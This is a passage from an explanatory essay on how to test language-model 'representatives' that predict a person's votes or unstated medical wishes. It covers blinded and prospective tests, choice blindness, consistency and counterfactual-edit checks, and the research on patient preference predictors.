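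However, every question in this test asked whether someone would buy a product at a given price. When the researchers applied the same approach to questions about cognitive biases, none of the nine personal characteristics they tried made a detectable difference compared with giving the model no personal information. With at most 20 people, this check could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. The researchers conclude that their evidence supports transfer to new people and products within the pricing task, but not to other subjects or kinds of question.

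They also trained a simple decision tree on participants' seven answers and 14 product features, then shuffled the answers among participants so that each prediction used someone else's. The tree's yes-or-no predictions didn't change. Any accuracy it had therefore came from general patterns in which products people buy, not from the individual's answers. This result applies to the tree, not the language model, but the town could run the same check on its representatives. If the model predicts Maya's votes equally well from Tom's record, her own record isn't improving its predictions.

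### Predicting first and asking later

The most direct test of the transfer assumption is a *prospective test*, in which researchers record the predictions before people answer. Peng and colleagues came close with their 19 new studies, but the public was already debating subjects such as hiring algorithms. There seems to be no published prospective test of how well a model predicts individuals' views on a political issue that later became important.

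Nobody can write a question about an issue that doesn't exist yet, but researchers could preserve the records, the instructions and an exact copy of the model, with no access to the internet. When a new issue appeared, they could put the question to the preserved copy, which would contain no information about events after the day they saved it. They could also use proposals scheduled for a public vote, which often exist in writing months before most voters have heard of them. In either case, they should deposit the predictions with someone else before collecting any answers, so that they can't later choose the version that did best.

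They should then ask people twice, once as soon as the issue appears and again after the public has debated it. Suppose they ask 1,000 residents the same yes-or-no question both times. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Prediction matches later answer | Prediction doesn't match later answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction matches early answer** | 520 | 180 |
| **Prediction doesn't match early answer** | 80 | 220 |

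The predictions were right for 700 people at first and 600 later. Each prediction stayed the same, so the 180 people predicted correctly only the first time and the 80 predicted correctly only the second time must have changed their answers. The other 220 gave the same answer twice and the model was wrong both times, so these are the clearest prediction errors. For the 180, the model predicted the first answer correctly but not the later change.

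Some of the 260 who switched may have given unstable answers. To estimate how many, researchers could ask some residents the question twice within two weeks, when there was little news about it. If 15% of them switched, researchers could expect about 150 of the 1,000 to switch without any real change of mind. But random switching should move about as many people towards the predictions as away from them. It can't explain the ten-point fall in accuracy, so the debate probably changed some people's minds.

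Which answer should count depends on what the town wants to know. If it will vote after the campaign, the later answer matters, and a prediction of people's first reactions has limited use. Asking early may affect the later answers, because people remember what they said or start paying attention to the issue. The researchers could check for this by asking some residents only at the end.

In the same session as the early question, researchers should also ask the residents some older questions whose answers they have withheld from the model. If the model is right 72% of the time on these and 61% on the new issue, and people's answers to both are about equally stable, the 11-point difference estimates how much accuracy the model lost on the new issue. Without this comparison, 61% might only mean that these residents are hard to predict.

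Such a test needs many issues as well as many people. Testing a thousand residents can show fairly precisely how well the model did on driverless ambulances, but its errors may share a cause. If a party campaign reversed the views of half the town, that alone would cause hundreds of errors. Testing 100 people on each of ten unrelated issues would better show how the model is likely to do on an eleventh.

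### Asking people to approve a prediction

It would be much quicker to show Maya the predicted vote and ask whether it is right. But she may form her opinion while looking at the prediction, and the prediction may influence it.

In the main experiment of *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three procedures. In one, an AI agent interviewed them briefly and then represented them in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafted the group's budget. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

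At the end of the study, participants rated how accurately the agent had represented their opinions and whether it had said things they would not have said. They generally thought it had represented them well. But they gave these ratings after the agent had spoken for them, and if their views had moved towards what it said, it would have seemed more accurate than it was. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points over the procedure in which the agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 points when they joined the discussion themselves. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, and there is no baseline for this because nobody restated a budget without going through a procedure in between.

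High approval may also be weak evidence that a representative captured anything particular to the person. In an earlier experiment in the same study, simulated people named the one rule they most wanted in a policy on groups of AI agents. They later found that rule in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in 69% of the policies written by groups that had not included them. Real people may be harder to satisfy. Still, an approval rate for Maya's representative would be more informative if the town also knew how often residents approve a prediction made for someone else.

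Research on *choice blindness* gives a stronger reason for caution. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the term in 2005, after an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People didn't notice most of the switches, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

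In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Johansson and colleagues found something similar with political opinions. During an election campaign, they asked Swedish voters about issues that divided the left and right. They secretly altered some of the answers so that the totals put each voter in the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain their positions. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the altered overall score as their own.

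The effect can last. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) that people's views were still closer to the altered answers a week later, especially if they had given arguments for those answers. So asking Maya to explain why she agrees with a prediction might make her approval look better founded while also increasing the prediction's influence on her views.

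These experiments differ from Maya's case in two ways. The participants believed the altered answers were their own, whereas the town would presumably tell Maya that a model had produced the prediction, which might make her more critical. But the participants had already answered the question, so they could in principle have noticed the change. Maya has never taken a position on driverless ambulances, so she has no earlier answer to compare with the prediction.

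A small calculation shows how misleading approval could be. Let *c* be the share of people who would accept whatever prediction they saw, and *A* the share of predictions that match what people would have said without seeing one. If *A* is the same among those who accept anything and everyone else, then

approval = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *A*

Suppose a third of residents would accept any extrapolation of their views, and the rest would accept only a correct one. A model that is right 70% of the time would get 80% approval, but one that flipped a coin and was right half the time would still get 67%.

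### Answer first, then see the prediction

A blinded test avoids this problem. The model makes its prediction and the researchers seal it. Maya then answers the question without seeing the prediction or hearing any argument from her representative, and the researchers compare the two. They show her the prediction only afterwards and ask what she thinks of it. If she prefers it to her own answer, they should record that separately. She may have found a better argument, or a confident text may have persuaded her, but either way the model did not predict her original answer.

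Researchers could measure how much predictions influence people by showing another group predictions of their answers before they respond. Randomly chosen members would see the real prediction and the rest would see its opposite. In the example with *c* = 1/3 and *A* = 0.7, 80% would approve the real predictions and 53% the reversed ones. The two rates add up to 1 + *c*, so their sum minus 1 is the share of people who accept any prediction. Because false feedback can change political attitudes, researchers should tell participants beforehand that some predictions may be wrong, explain afterwards which ones were reversed, and never do this with a real vote.

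The policy consultation study already collected much of the data a blinded test needs. Each participant went through three procedures on three different topics and stated a preferred budget at the start of each. Researchers could give a model someone's interview about privacy, have it predict their budget on deepfakes, and compare the prediction with the budget they stated before discussing deepfakes. The test would be imperfect because the first discussion might have influenced their views on the second topic. The topics are also not new public issues, though the model would still have to extrapolate from one to another.

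Such a test would also need a baseline, because budgets can look similar by chance. The study measures similarity on a scale where 100 means two budgets are identical and 0 means they have no spending in common. In one experiment with simulated people, a group's final budget scored 75.0 on average against the budget preferred by a person whose agent took part, while budgets from other groups on the same topic scored 68.8. A prediction that scored 69 for a real participant might therefore reflect nothing specific to that person.

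A town that ran a blinded test with Maya would have her answer and no longer need the prediction. It would have to test a random sample of residents and use the result to judge the predictions for everyone else. But many people in the sample would decline to answer, and the model might predict their views less accurately than those of the people who took part. Those who declined may also be the residents whose votes the town would most often leave to a representative.

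## What can consistency checks show without a known answer?

Even before Maya answers the ambulance question, the town can ask her representative many related questions, or change parts of her record, and see whether the answers fit together. If the representative says yes both when asked whether to approve the scheme and when asked whether to reject it, the town can tell that something is wrong without knowing Maya's view.

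| Check | Expected result | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question, or reword it without changing its meaning | The same answer | The answer depends on chance or phrasing |
| Negate the question | The opposite answer | The model favours one of the words "yes" and "no" |
| Change a detail in the record that should not matter | The same answer | The model relies on something irrelevant |
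| Reverse a recorded view that should matter | The answer moves in the expected direction | The model ignores that view, or something else outweighs it |
| Delete the demographic facts | Little change, if the rest of the record bears on the question | The answer may be a demographic stereotype |
| Substitute another person's record | A different answer, if the two people differ on relevant points | The record has little influence on the answer |
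| Compare answers on linked issues | No contradictions | At least one of the answers is wrong |

### Repeating, rewording and negating

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If 20 runs on Maya's record give 11 yes votes and 9 no votes, the vote the town receives is close to a coin flip. A representative that reports a probability should give roughly the same probability on every run.

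*QSTN* (2025) describes software that automates the rewording. It can reverse the order of the answer options, change their labels, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole question. Wording also affects people, so it isn't always obvious whether the answer should stay the same. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that language models react to wording changes that don't change people's answers, which is clearly a fault. But if a change in wording would also change Maya's answer, and the town wants the answer she would give today, her representative's answer should change too. The check therefore gives a clear result only for rewordings that researchers have already tried on people.

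The town could ask both whether it should approve driverless ambulances and whether it should reject them. A yes to both would suggest acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, which one estimate puts at around 10% in people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier study for adding phrases such as "don't you agree" to its questions, since the added words could affect the answers. It is safer to change only "approve" to "reject" and keep the rest of the wording the same.

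The two versions must also be real opposites. If Maya wants to see a trial first, she could answer no both to approving the scheme now and to rejecting it for good without contradicting herself.

### Invariance and sensitivity

The next two checks change the record. For edits that should make no difference, the *invariance rate* is

invariance = irrelevant edits that leave the answer unchanged / all irrelevant edits

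For edits that should make a difference, the *sensitivity rate* is

sensitivity = relevant edits that move the answer in the expected direction / all relevant edits

A tester needs to measure both invariance and sensitivity, because a model that ignored the record completely would have an invariance rate of 100% but a sensitivity rate of zero.

Suppose Maya's representative gives a 30% chance that she would vote yes. The tester changes only her home region in the record, from the north of the country to the south, and gets 33%. If the tester decided beforehand to ignore changes of less than 10 points, the prediction counts as unchanged. The tester then restores her home region and changes her distrust of technology firms to general trust. One would expect this to make her keener on the ambulances. If the chance rises to 52%, the edit counts towards sensitivity. If it rises only to 34%, it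 doesn't, and the original prediction may have had little to do with her distrust.

Using probabilities matters here. A move from 10% to 40% would be large, but the predicted vote would be no both times.

The edit also has to change every passage that states or implies the detail. If Maya says elsewhere in her interview that she would never let a smart speaker into her house, changing only one sentence about technology firms makes the record contradict itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a model make such edits, with instructions to rewrite only the clauses that state the chosen fact, leave everything else unchanged, and then judge whether the result is coherent. The paper's texts mostly state each fact about a person in a separate short clause, so they are much easier to edit cleanly than a two-hour interview would be.

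### How much change is normal?

Even a good edit can mislead if any change to the text would have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

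Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

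For Maya, the tester should try two separate changes: replacing her home region with another, and rewording the sentence about it while keeping the region the same. If each change moves the prediction by three points, the region itself has no visible effect.

Averages can hide effects too. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, controlled by AI agents with 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect on the posts that X showed. For particular personas they had effects in different directions, and about twice as many were significant as expected by chance. Similarly, a representative might become more favourable to the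 ambulances when the tester moves Maya south and less favourable when the tester moves Tom south. The average change would be near zero even though the region affected both predictions.

### Unrelated choices that change anyway

Irrelevant details influence simulated people, sometimes even when the prompt rules this out. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told a model that a user either liked or disliked risk, then asked whether the user would choose a bright orange phone case or a dull grey one. The choice of colour often depended on the user's attitude to risk.

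That alone may be reasonable, since the model had no information about the user's taste in colours and may have inferred that bold people like bold colours. So the researchers added a statement about colour. When it gave a clear preference, such as for muted finishes, the user's attitude to risk changed the probability of choosing an option by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of 477 invented situations. When the statement was that the user had no particular preference, a shift that large occurred in 37.7% to 76.3% of situations, depending on which of five models was used.

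Ren and colleagues also checked that the description of risk still affected choices about risk, such as whether to take a region with variable or stable sales. This check rules out a model that looks stable because it ignores the description, which is also the reason to measure sensitivity alongside invariance.

The failure can change the result of an experiment. When the researchers attached colour labels to the brochures of two investment funds, the measured effect of risk preference on the choice of fund changed by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no preference between colours. So stating in Maya's record that her region has no bearing on her views might not stop it from influencing the vote, and the representative's assurance that it didn't would be weak evidence.

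A larger model won't necessarily help. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested how personas affect task performance and found that irrelevant persona attributes changed the results and that using larger models did not solve the problem.

### Who decides which edits are relevant?

Maya's home region may be relevant after all. If the south is remote and patients there wait an hour for an ambulance, residents have a good reason to want more vehicles. A tester who hadn't thought of this would mark a sensible change in the prediction as an error.

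The opposite mistake is worse. If the tester believes that southerners distrust new technology and so expects the prediction to become less favourable, models that reproduce this stereotype will pass and others will fail.

Reversing Maya's distrust of technology firms as a check also assumes that this distrust affects her vote. People who trust such firms may well favour driverless ambulances more on average. But if Maya's real concern is whether a frightened patient has someone to talk to, her trust in the manufacturer would hardly affect her vote, so an accurate representative would fail the check.

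Statistics cannot determine whether an attribute should affect a model's answer. Yang and colleagues point out that their method measures whether a model is unusually sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents a way to train models to give equally good responses to prompts that differ only in demographic details. Its evaluation separates out cases where those details are causally relevant, because the answer ought to change in those cases, so someone has to sort the cases before testing.

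Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, show how simulated answers can match expectations and still be caricatures. They proposed three inexpensive quality checks that an organisation could run before paying for a large survey. They tested the checks by having models rate how harmful various claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women or from a neutral position. Fact-checkers could use such ratings to decide what to review first. The 160 claims included some on divisive subjects, such as abortion and immigration, some on less divisive ones, and harmless control statements like "A circle is round."

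The first check is for logical consistency. If a model's simulated men rate a claim 3 and its simulated women rate it 5, its average person's rating should fall somewhere between them. The researchers tried four wordings of the neutral prompt on four divisive topics. Mistral-Large failed with every wording on every topic. Llama 3 passed with all four wordings on claims about Black Americans, but with none on abortion or LGBTQ issues.

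The second check compared three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released over about seven months. Simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about two points between the first version and the last. The neutral ratings of the control statements also moved, by about half a point. A town that tested Maya's representative in spring could get different votes from an updated model in autumn.

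The third check compares the models' answers with what people who know the subject expect. The researchers expected men and women to differ on abortion and agree on the control statements. GPT-4 showed no gap between men and women on the control statements, but its gap on abortion was only 0.07 points. The oldest version of GPT-3.5 showed the expected gap on abortion (2.09 points), but also a small but significant gap on the control statements. None of the seven models and versions met both expectations, and none passed all the quality checks.

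Neumann and colleagues also collected a small sample of human ratings, which imply that the real gap on abortion was a little under one point. The oldest GPT-3.5 produced a gap more than twice that size but still met the expectation, which was only that a gap should exist. Similarly, if the town only expects retired nurses to be warier of the ambulances than software engineers are, it will also accept a representative that portrays every one of those nurses as firmly opposed to them.

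One partial remedy is to let Maya choose the edits. Before the test, the town could ask her which facts about her should affect decisions made on her behalf. Her answers might not predict her own behaviour well, but the test would reflect her idea of what matters. The town could also check whether region still predicts other residents' answers to similar questions after accounting for everything else. That would show whether region matters for residents in general, though Maya could still be an exception.

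### Deleting demographics and swapping records

Deleting demographic facts tests for the stereotyping described earlier. If Maya's representative votes no with her full record and yes once her age and sex are gone, those two facts decided the vote. (They might have been good reasons, if her age means that she expects to need an ambulance soon.)

The town should check this separately for each question. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) compared models' predictions with and without personal descriptions, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the U.S. World Values Survey. On most questions the descriptions made little difference, but they greatly distorted predictions for a few questions and some underrepresented groups. Demographics could therefore distort predictions about the ambulances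 even if they barely matter on average.

A vote that stays the same after the deletion could still come from a stereotype, because the model can rely on other parts of the record. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions as each person. When they withheld the attribute that had most influenced the answers to a question, the second most influential attribute became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting Maya's age from her record leaves the word "retired", from which a model can infer much the same thing.

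A broader test is to substitute someone else's record, which is the test the decision tree in the previous section failed. The choice of substitute matters. If the town swaps Maya's record for that of Tom, a young software engineer, a different vote might only reflect his age and job. A better substitute would be another retired nurse of the same age who votes for the same party but loves new technology. If the two women get the same prediction on every technology question, the representative is probably basing its predictions on the age, job and party they share.

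Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, replace one item at a time in a user's history with an item from another user. The replacement matches the original in subject, length and relevance to the request, but is not matched on what the other user did. For Maya, the tester could replace her comments on technology firms with another resident's comments on the same firms and leave the rest of her record unchanged. If enthusiastic and hostile comments lead to the same predicted vote, her own comments contribute nothing specific to her.

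However, Liu and colleagues had each user's real response, so they could measure whether the user's own item made that response more likely than the substitute did. The town has no real response from Maya about the ambulances, so it can see that swapping the comments changes the vote, but not which of the two votes is closer to hers.

### Linked issues and cross-examination

The strongest links between questions are logical. Maya opposes most new taxes, so if her representative supports driverless ambulances funded by a new tax but opposes an identical scheme that costs the town nothing, at least one answer is almost certainly wrong.

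Most links between opinions are looser. Ma and Powell say attitudes can be connected by ideology and social norms, as well as by logic and people's understanding of cause and effect. Conservatives, for instance, tend to be sceptical of modern art and to oppose legal abortion. But a conservative who collects abstract paintings isn't contradicting herself. Checks based on links like this penalise a representative for describing an unusual person correctly.

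*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by checking facts. Its method comes from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who exposed false identities by asking connected questions, comparing the answers with outside evidence and then asking again. PICON automates this with language models. It asks 10 basic questions about age, work, family and the like, then 40 more that build on earlier answers. It looks up named places and organisations on the web, and finally repeats the basic questions.

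A long chain of answers can reveal a contradiction even when every pair of answers is consistent. For example, one simulated person named their spouse, later said that someone of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate.

PICON gives three scores from 0 to 1. Internal consistency combines the share of answers that are free of contradiction, *N*, with the share that give a real answer to the question, *C*:

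internal consistency = 2 × *N* × *C* / (*N* + *C*)

This formula gives a low score if either number is low, so an agent can't score well by refusing to answer. External consistency uses the same formula to combine how often an agent makes checkable claims with how rarely information on the web refutes them. Retest consistency is the share of basic questions that the agent answers the same way when asked again at the end of the session.

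The researchers tested ten simulated people from each of eight groups and asked 63 real people the same questions. The table shows results for the real people and four of the eight groups. Character.ai is a commercial chatbot service, OpenCharacter is a fine-tuned model, and Nemotron is a collection of invented people designed to match national statistics.

| Group | Free of contradiction | Real answers | Internal | External | Retest |
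|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched the humans on all three scores, although some did better on one. The digital twins built from Twin-2K-500 contradicted themselves less often than real people, but their internal score was low because they gave a real answer to only 38% of the questions.

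That could be partly a virtue in a representative. PICON counts "I don't know" as a failure to cooperate, but its questions cover personal details that a set of survey answers often won't contain. When Kim and colleagues questioned one agent from each group at length on a single topic, the agents from Character.ai and Human Simulacra, another of the eight groups, kept answering and contradicted themselves more. The researchers take this as a sign that these agents were making up details missing from their profiles. A score that rewards full answers can therefore favour a representative that invents parts of Maya's life.

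The agents' answers were also stable partly because the agents could still see their earlier answers at the retest. When the researchers asked the basic questions again in a new session, the twins' consistency fell from 0.95 to 0.79.

PICON leaves out preferences, values and personality because real people hold views that seem to conflict. It might show that a representative gets Maya's past work as a nurse wrong, but it can't show whether the representative gets her vote on the ambulances right.

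### How a stereotype can pass

A representative whose only rule is that retired women oppose driverless vehicles would pass every stability check. It would give the same answer whenever the town repeated or reworded the question, and the opposite answer when the town negated it. Its answer would also stay the same if Maya were moved to another region.

Other checks would catch this rule. Reversing Maya's distrust of technology firms doesn't change the predicted vote, so sensitivity is zero. Deleting her age and sex leaves the rule with no inputs. The rule also predicts the same vote for Maya and a retired woman who loves gadgets.

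Another possible rule is that people who distrust technology firms oppose anything driverless. This rule uses something Maya said. The predicted vote changes when the tester reverses Maya's distrust, stays the same when the tester removes the demographics, and differs for the neighbour who loves gadgets, so the rule passes every check in the catalogue. But Maya may be an exception, because she spent years watching patients wait for ambulances that came too late. The rule would then be wrong about her, and no edit to her record would reveal the error, because her record doesn't include those years.

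Suchecki and Florès found that models can answer consistently without closely matching the people they are asked to simulate. When the researchers ran the same profile again, the variation in answers was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained. But the answers' correlation with those of the people described was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Their correlation with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile was higher, at 0.59 and 0.55, so the models were mostly giving a typical answer for each profile.

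A failed check can therefore be a good reason to reject a representative, while a pass leaves open whether the vote is Maya's.

### People are less coherent than their simulations

Some checks can favour the worse model, because real people's opinions are only loosely related. Park and colleagues measured how strongly answers to pairs of General Social Survey questions were correlated, ignoring whether the correlation was positive or negative. The average was 0.12 among the participants, compared with 0.36 in predictions from demographic facts. In predictions from interviews and survey answers combined, it was 0.21, which is still too high.

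They also calculated how much of the variation in all the answers could be explained by a single underlying dimension, similar to a left–right scale. It explained 14% of the variation in the participants' answers, 43% in predictions from demographic facts and 24% in predictions from the combined record.

Unstable answers explain part of this difference. If people answer somewhat at random, the links between their answers look weaker than the links between their underlying views. For questions with ordered options, participants' answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76. Dividing 0.12 by 0.76 gives a rough corrected value of about 0.16. That is still below 0.21 and far below 0.36, so the models do seem to overstate how closely people's opinions are linked.

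Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in Europe. They estimated how many independent dimensions the answers to their 15 questions contained. The estimate would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if a single dimension determined them all. It was 9.7 for people's answers, 5.0 for Gemini's and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reports that a person's behaviour varies more across contexts than people vary from each other, and argues that no fixed description, however detailed, can capture this. Maya might argue for the ambulances among former colleagues who are short of staff, and against them at a meeting about the town's budget. A representative that took the same position in both places would be more consistent than she is.

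A perfectly coherent set of predictions can be a sign of error, but low coherence doesn't show that predictions are good, since random answers would be even less coherent. Park and colleagues tried five kinds of record, and the short self-descriptions produced both the weakest links between answers and the least accurate predictions. The researchers attribute the weak links to noise.

These correlations describe a whole sample, so the town can't calculate one for Maya alone. It could count how many of her recorded political answers go against the majority view in her party, then do the same for the representative's predictions on similar questions. If 12 of 40 recorded answers go against the majority but only 2 of 40 predicted ones do, the representative has probably made her too typical of her party. For a fair comparison, the town should draw the predicted answers at random according to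 the representative's stated probabilities, since best guesses vary less than real answers.

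## How well can a patient's unstated wishes be predicted?

Suppose a severe stroke leaves Maya unable to speak or understand questions. Her doctors need to know whether to try to restart her heart if it stops, but her record doesn't mention resuscitation. Hospitals have long had to make such decisions, so medicine has the longest history of research on answering for a person who can't be asked.

Under the usual standard, *substituted judgment*, the person deciding for a patient should try to choose as the patient would have. The medical literature calls this person, often a relative, a *surrogate*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts substituted judgment with the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's well-being. The two standards can conflict. A doctor might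 think that another six months of life would be good for Maya, even though she would have refused them because she would spend them on a ventilator.

An advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes beforehand, would remove much of the guesswork. But most people never write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. (Whether Maya ever formed a wish about resuscitation is a separate problem, as it was with her view of the ambulances.)

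### How accurate are relatives?

An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's decision, so researchers study people who can still answer. They describe a hypothetical situation, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, and ask whether the person would want a particular treatment. Separately, they ask the person's surrogate to predict the answer.

In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

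This figure depends partly on the review's decision to count people who said they were uncertain as accepting treatment. The rule reflects what would happen in practice, because hospitals usually treat patients whose wishes nobody knows, but it is a poor measure of how well surrogates understand patients. If Maya was uncertain about a ventilator, the review would count her sister as right for predicting that she would accept it and wrong for predicting that she would refuse, even though Maya leaned neither way.

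The rule also affects what counts as a good score. Suppose that of 100 patients, 50 accept a treatment, 20 are uncertain and 30 refuse. Under the rule, someone who knew nothing about them could predict that all would accept and be right 70% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which understates the review's 68% if chance means flipping a coin. But how much knowledge of the individual patient that 68% shows depends on how evenly the patients' answers were divided.

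Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, in which most people's end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A sister who correctly remembers what Maya said five years ago, or a model trained on Maya's old emails, could therefore be wrong about what Maya wanted last week.

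### Predicting from similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that an algorithm could help surrogates. Their *patient preference predictor* would start with a large survey asking people which treatments they would want in various situations. It would then look for links between their answers and demographic facts such as age and sex. For Maya, it would report what people like her tend to choose, with a confidence level. This demographic prediction is more trustworthy than a language model's stereotype of a retired nurse because it is based on real people's answers to questions about treatment.

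In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues review the evidence for personalized predictions of patients' preferences and conclude that these might well be more accurate than the predictions of most next of kin.

Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares relying on such a prediction to criminal sentencing. A judge should not give someone a longer sentence because people of the same race reoffend more often, since the correlation does not identify anything that disposes that offender to reoffend. He argues that a decision about resuscitation should likewise depend on what disposes the particular patient to want or refuse it.

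Medical data can also skew predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of both cultural differences and historical mistrust. An algorithm trained on these orders would tend to predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation. If the patient would have refused it, the prediction would be wrong partly because earlier patients mistrusted hospitals.

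### Predicting from the patient's own words

In the same article, Earp and colleagues responded to this criticism by proposing a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a large language model fine-tuned on material specific to the patient, such as emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. The training material could also include people's answers to hypothetical treatment questions or the results of experiments designed to reveal their values. Earp and colleagues argue that P4 might be more accurate than the population-based predictor, and that its predictions would more directly reflect the patient's own reasons.

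Rid and Wendler later joined Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues in replying to critics. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) describes the predictor as an optional source of information for families and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. The team had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### What have tests shown so far?

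Starke, Jox and colleagues, some of whom had criticised the language-model proposal, built a predictor with more conventional machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was correct 70.6% of the time.

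Comparing the models with partners is more informative than comparing them with the 68% in the earlier review, because the partners and the models predicted the same people's answers. The result is fairly precise, with a sampling error of about two points either way on 1,811 people. But it covers only one general question about one treatment, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much information about individuals a model captures.

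Earp and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect that fine-tuning on personal data will only increase accuracy, perhaps by a lot. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes this assumption as driving a race toward ever more complex models. Research on digital twins gives some reason to doubt it, since predictions based on hundreds of answers about a person were sometimes hardly more accurate than predictions based on a few demographic facts.

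The proponents also compare two figures that measure different things. They cite the interview study by Park and colleagues and suggest that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that 85% is normalised accuracy. The model's raw predictions were wrong about a third of the time, much like the surrogates'. (Many of the survey questions had more than two options, so the raw figures aren't directly comparable either.)

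Language models have done about as well in *choice experiments*, in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical treatments with different features. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, GPT-4 predicted respondents' choices correctly about 70% of the time. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, point out that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which people had similar preferences, so it was still unclear whether the models could predict how one patient's choices would differ from another's.

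*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly, using decisions about who should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. But a small neural network trained separately on each person's 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also be undecided. So the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models didn't use. However, the test decisions had the same structure as the examples, so this was an easier task than working out Maya's wishes from her emails.

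A high score from a small trial would need more caution. Suppose a predictor was right 82% of the time in a trial with only 12 patients. Asking each patient more questions can't make up for having so few people, because the predictor may be much more accurate for some patients than for others. If its accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 92%. The lower end is barely above the accuracy Starke, Jox and colleagues achieved with a survey. Such a result would justify a larger trial, but a hospital could not rely on it.

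### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that accuracy would not be enough. The advantage of a personalised predictor over the population-based version is supposed to be that it bases its answer on evidence of the patient's own values. She argues that a predictor is unnecessary when such evidence exists and can't help when it doesn't.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose a month earlier Alice had messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". A model fine-tuned on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could read the message themselves. They would also see that it was recent and part of a long, serious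 conversation, context that fine-tuning loses.

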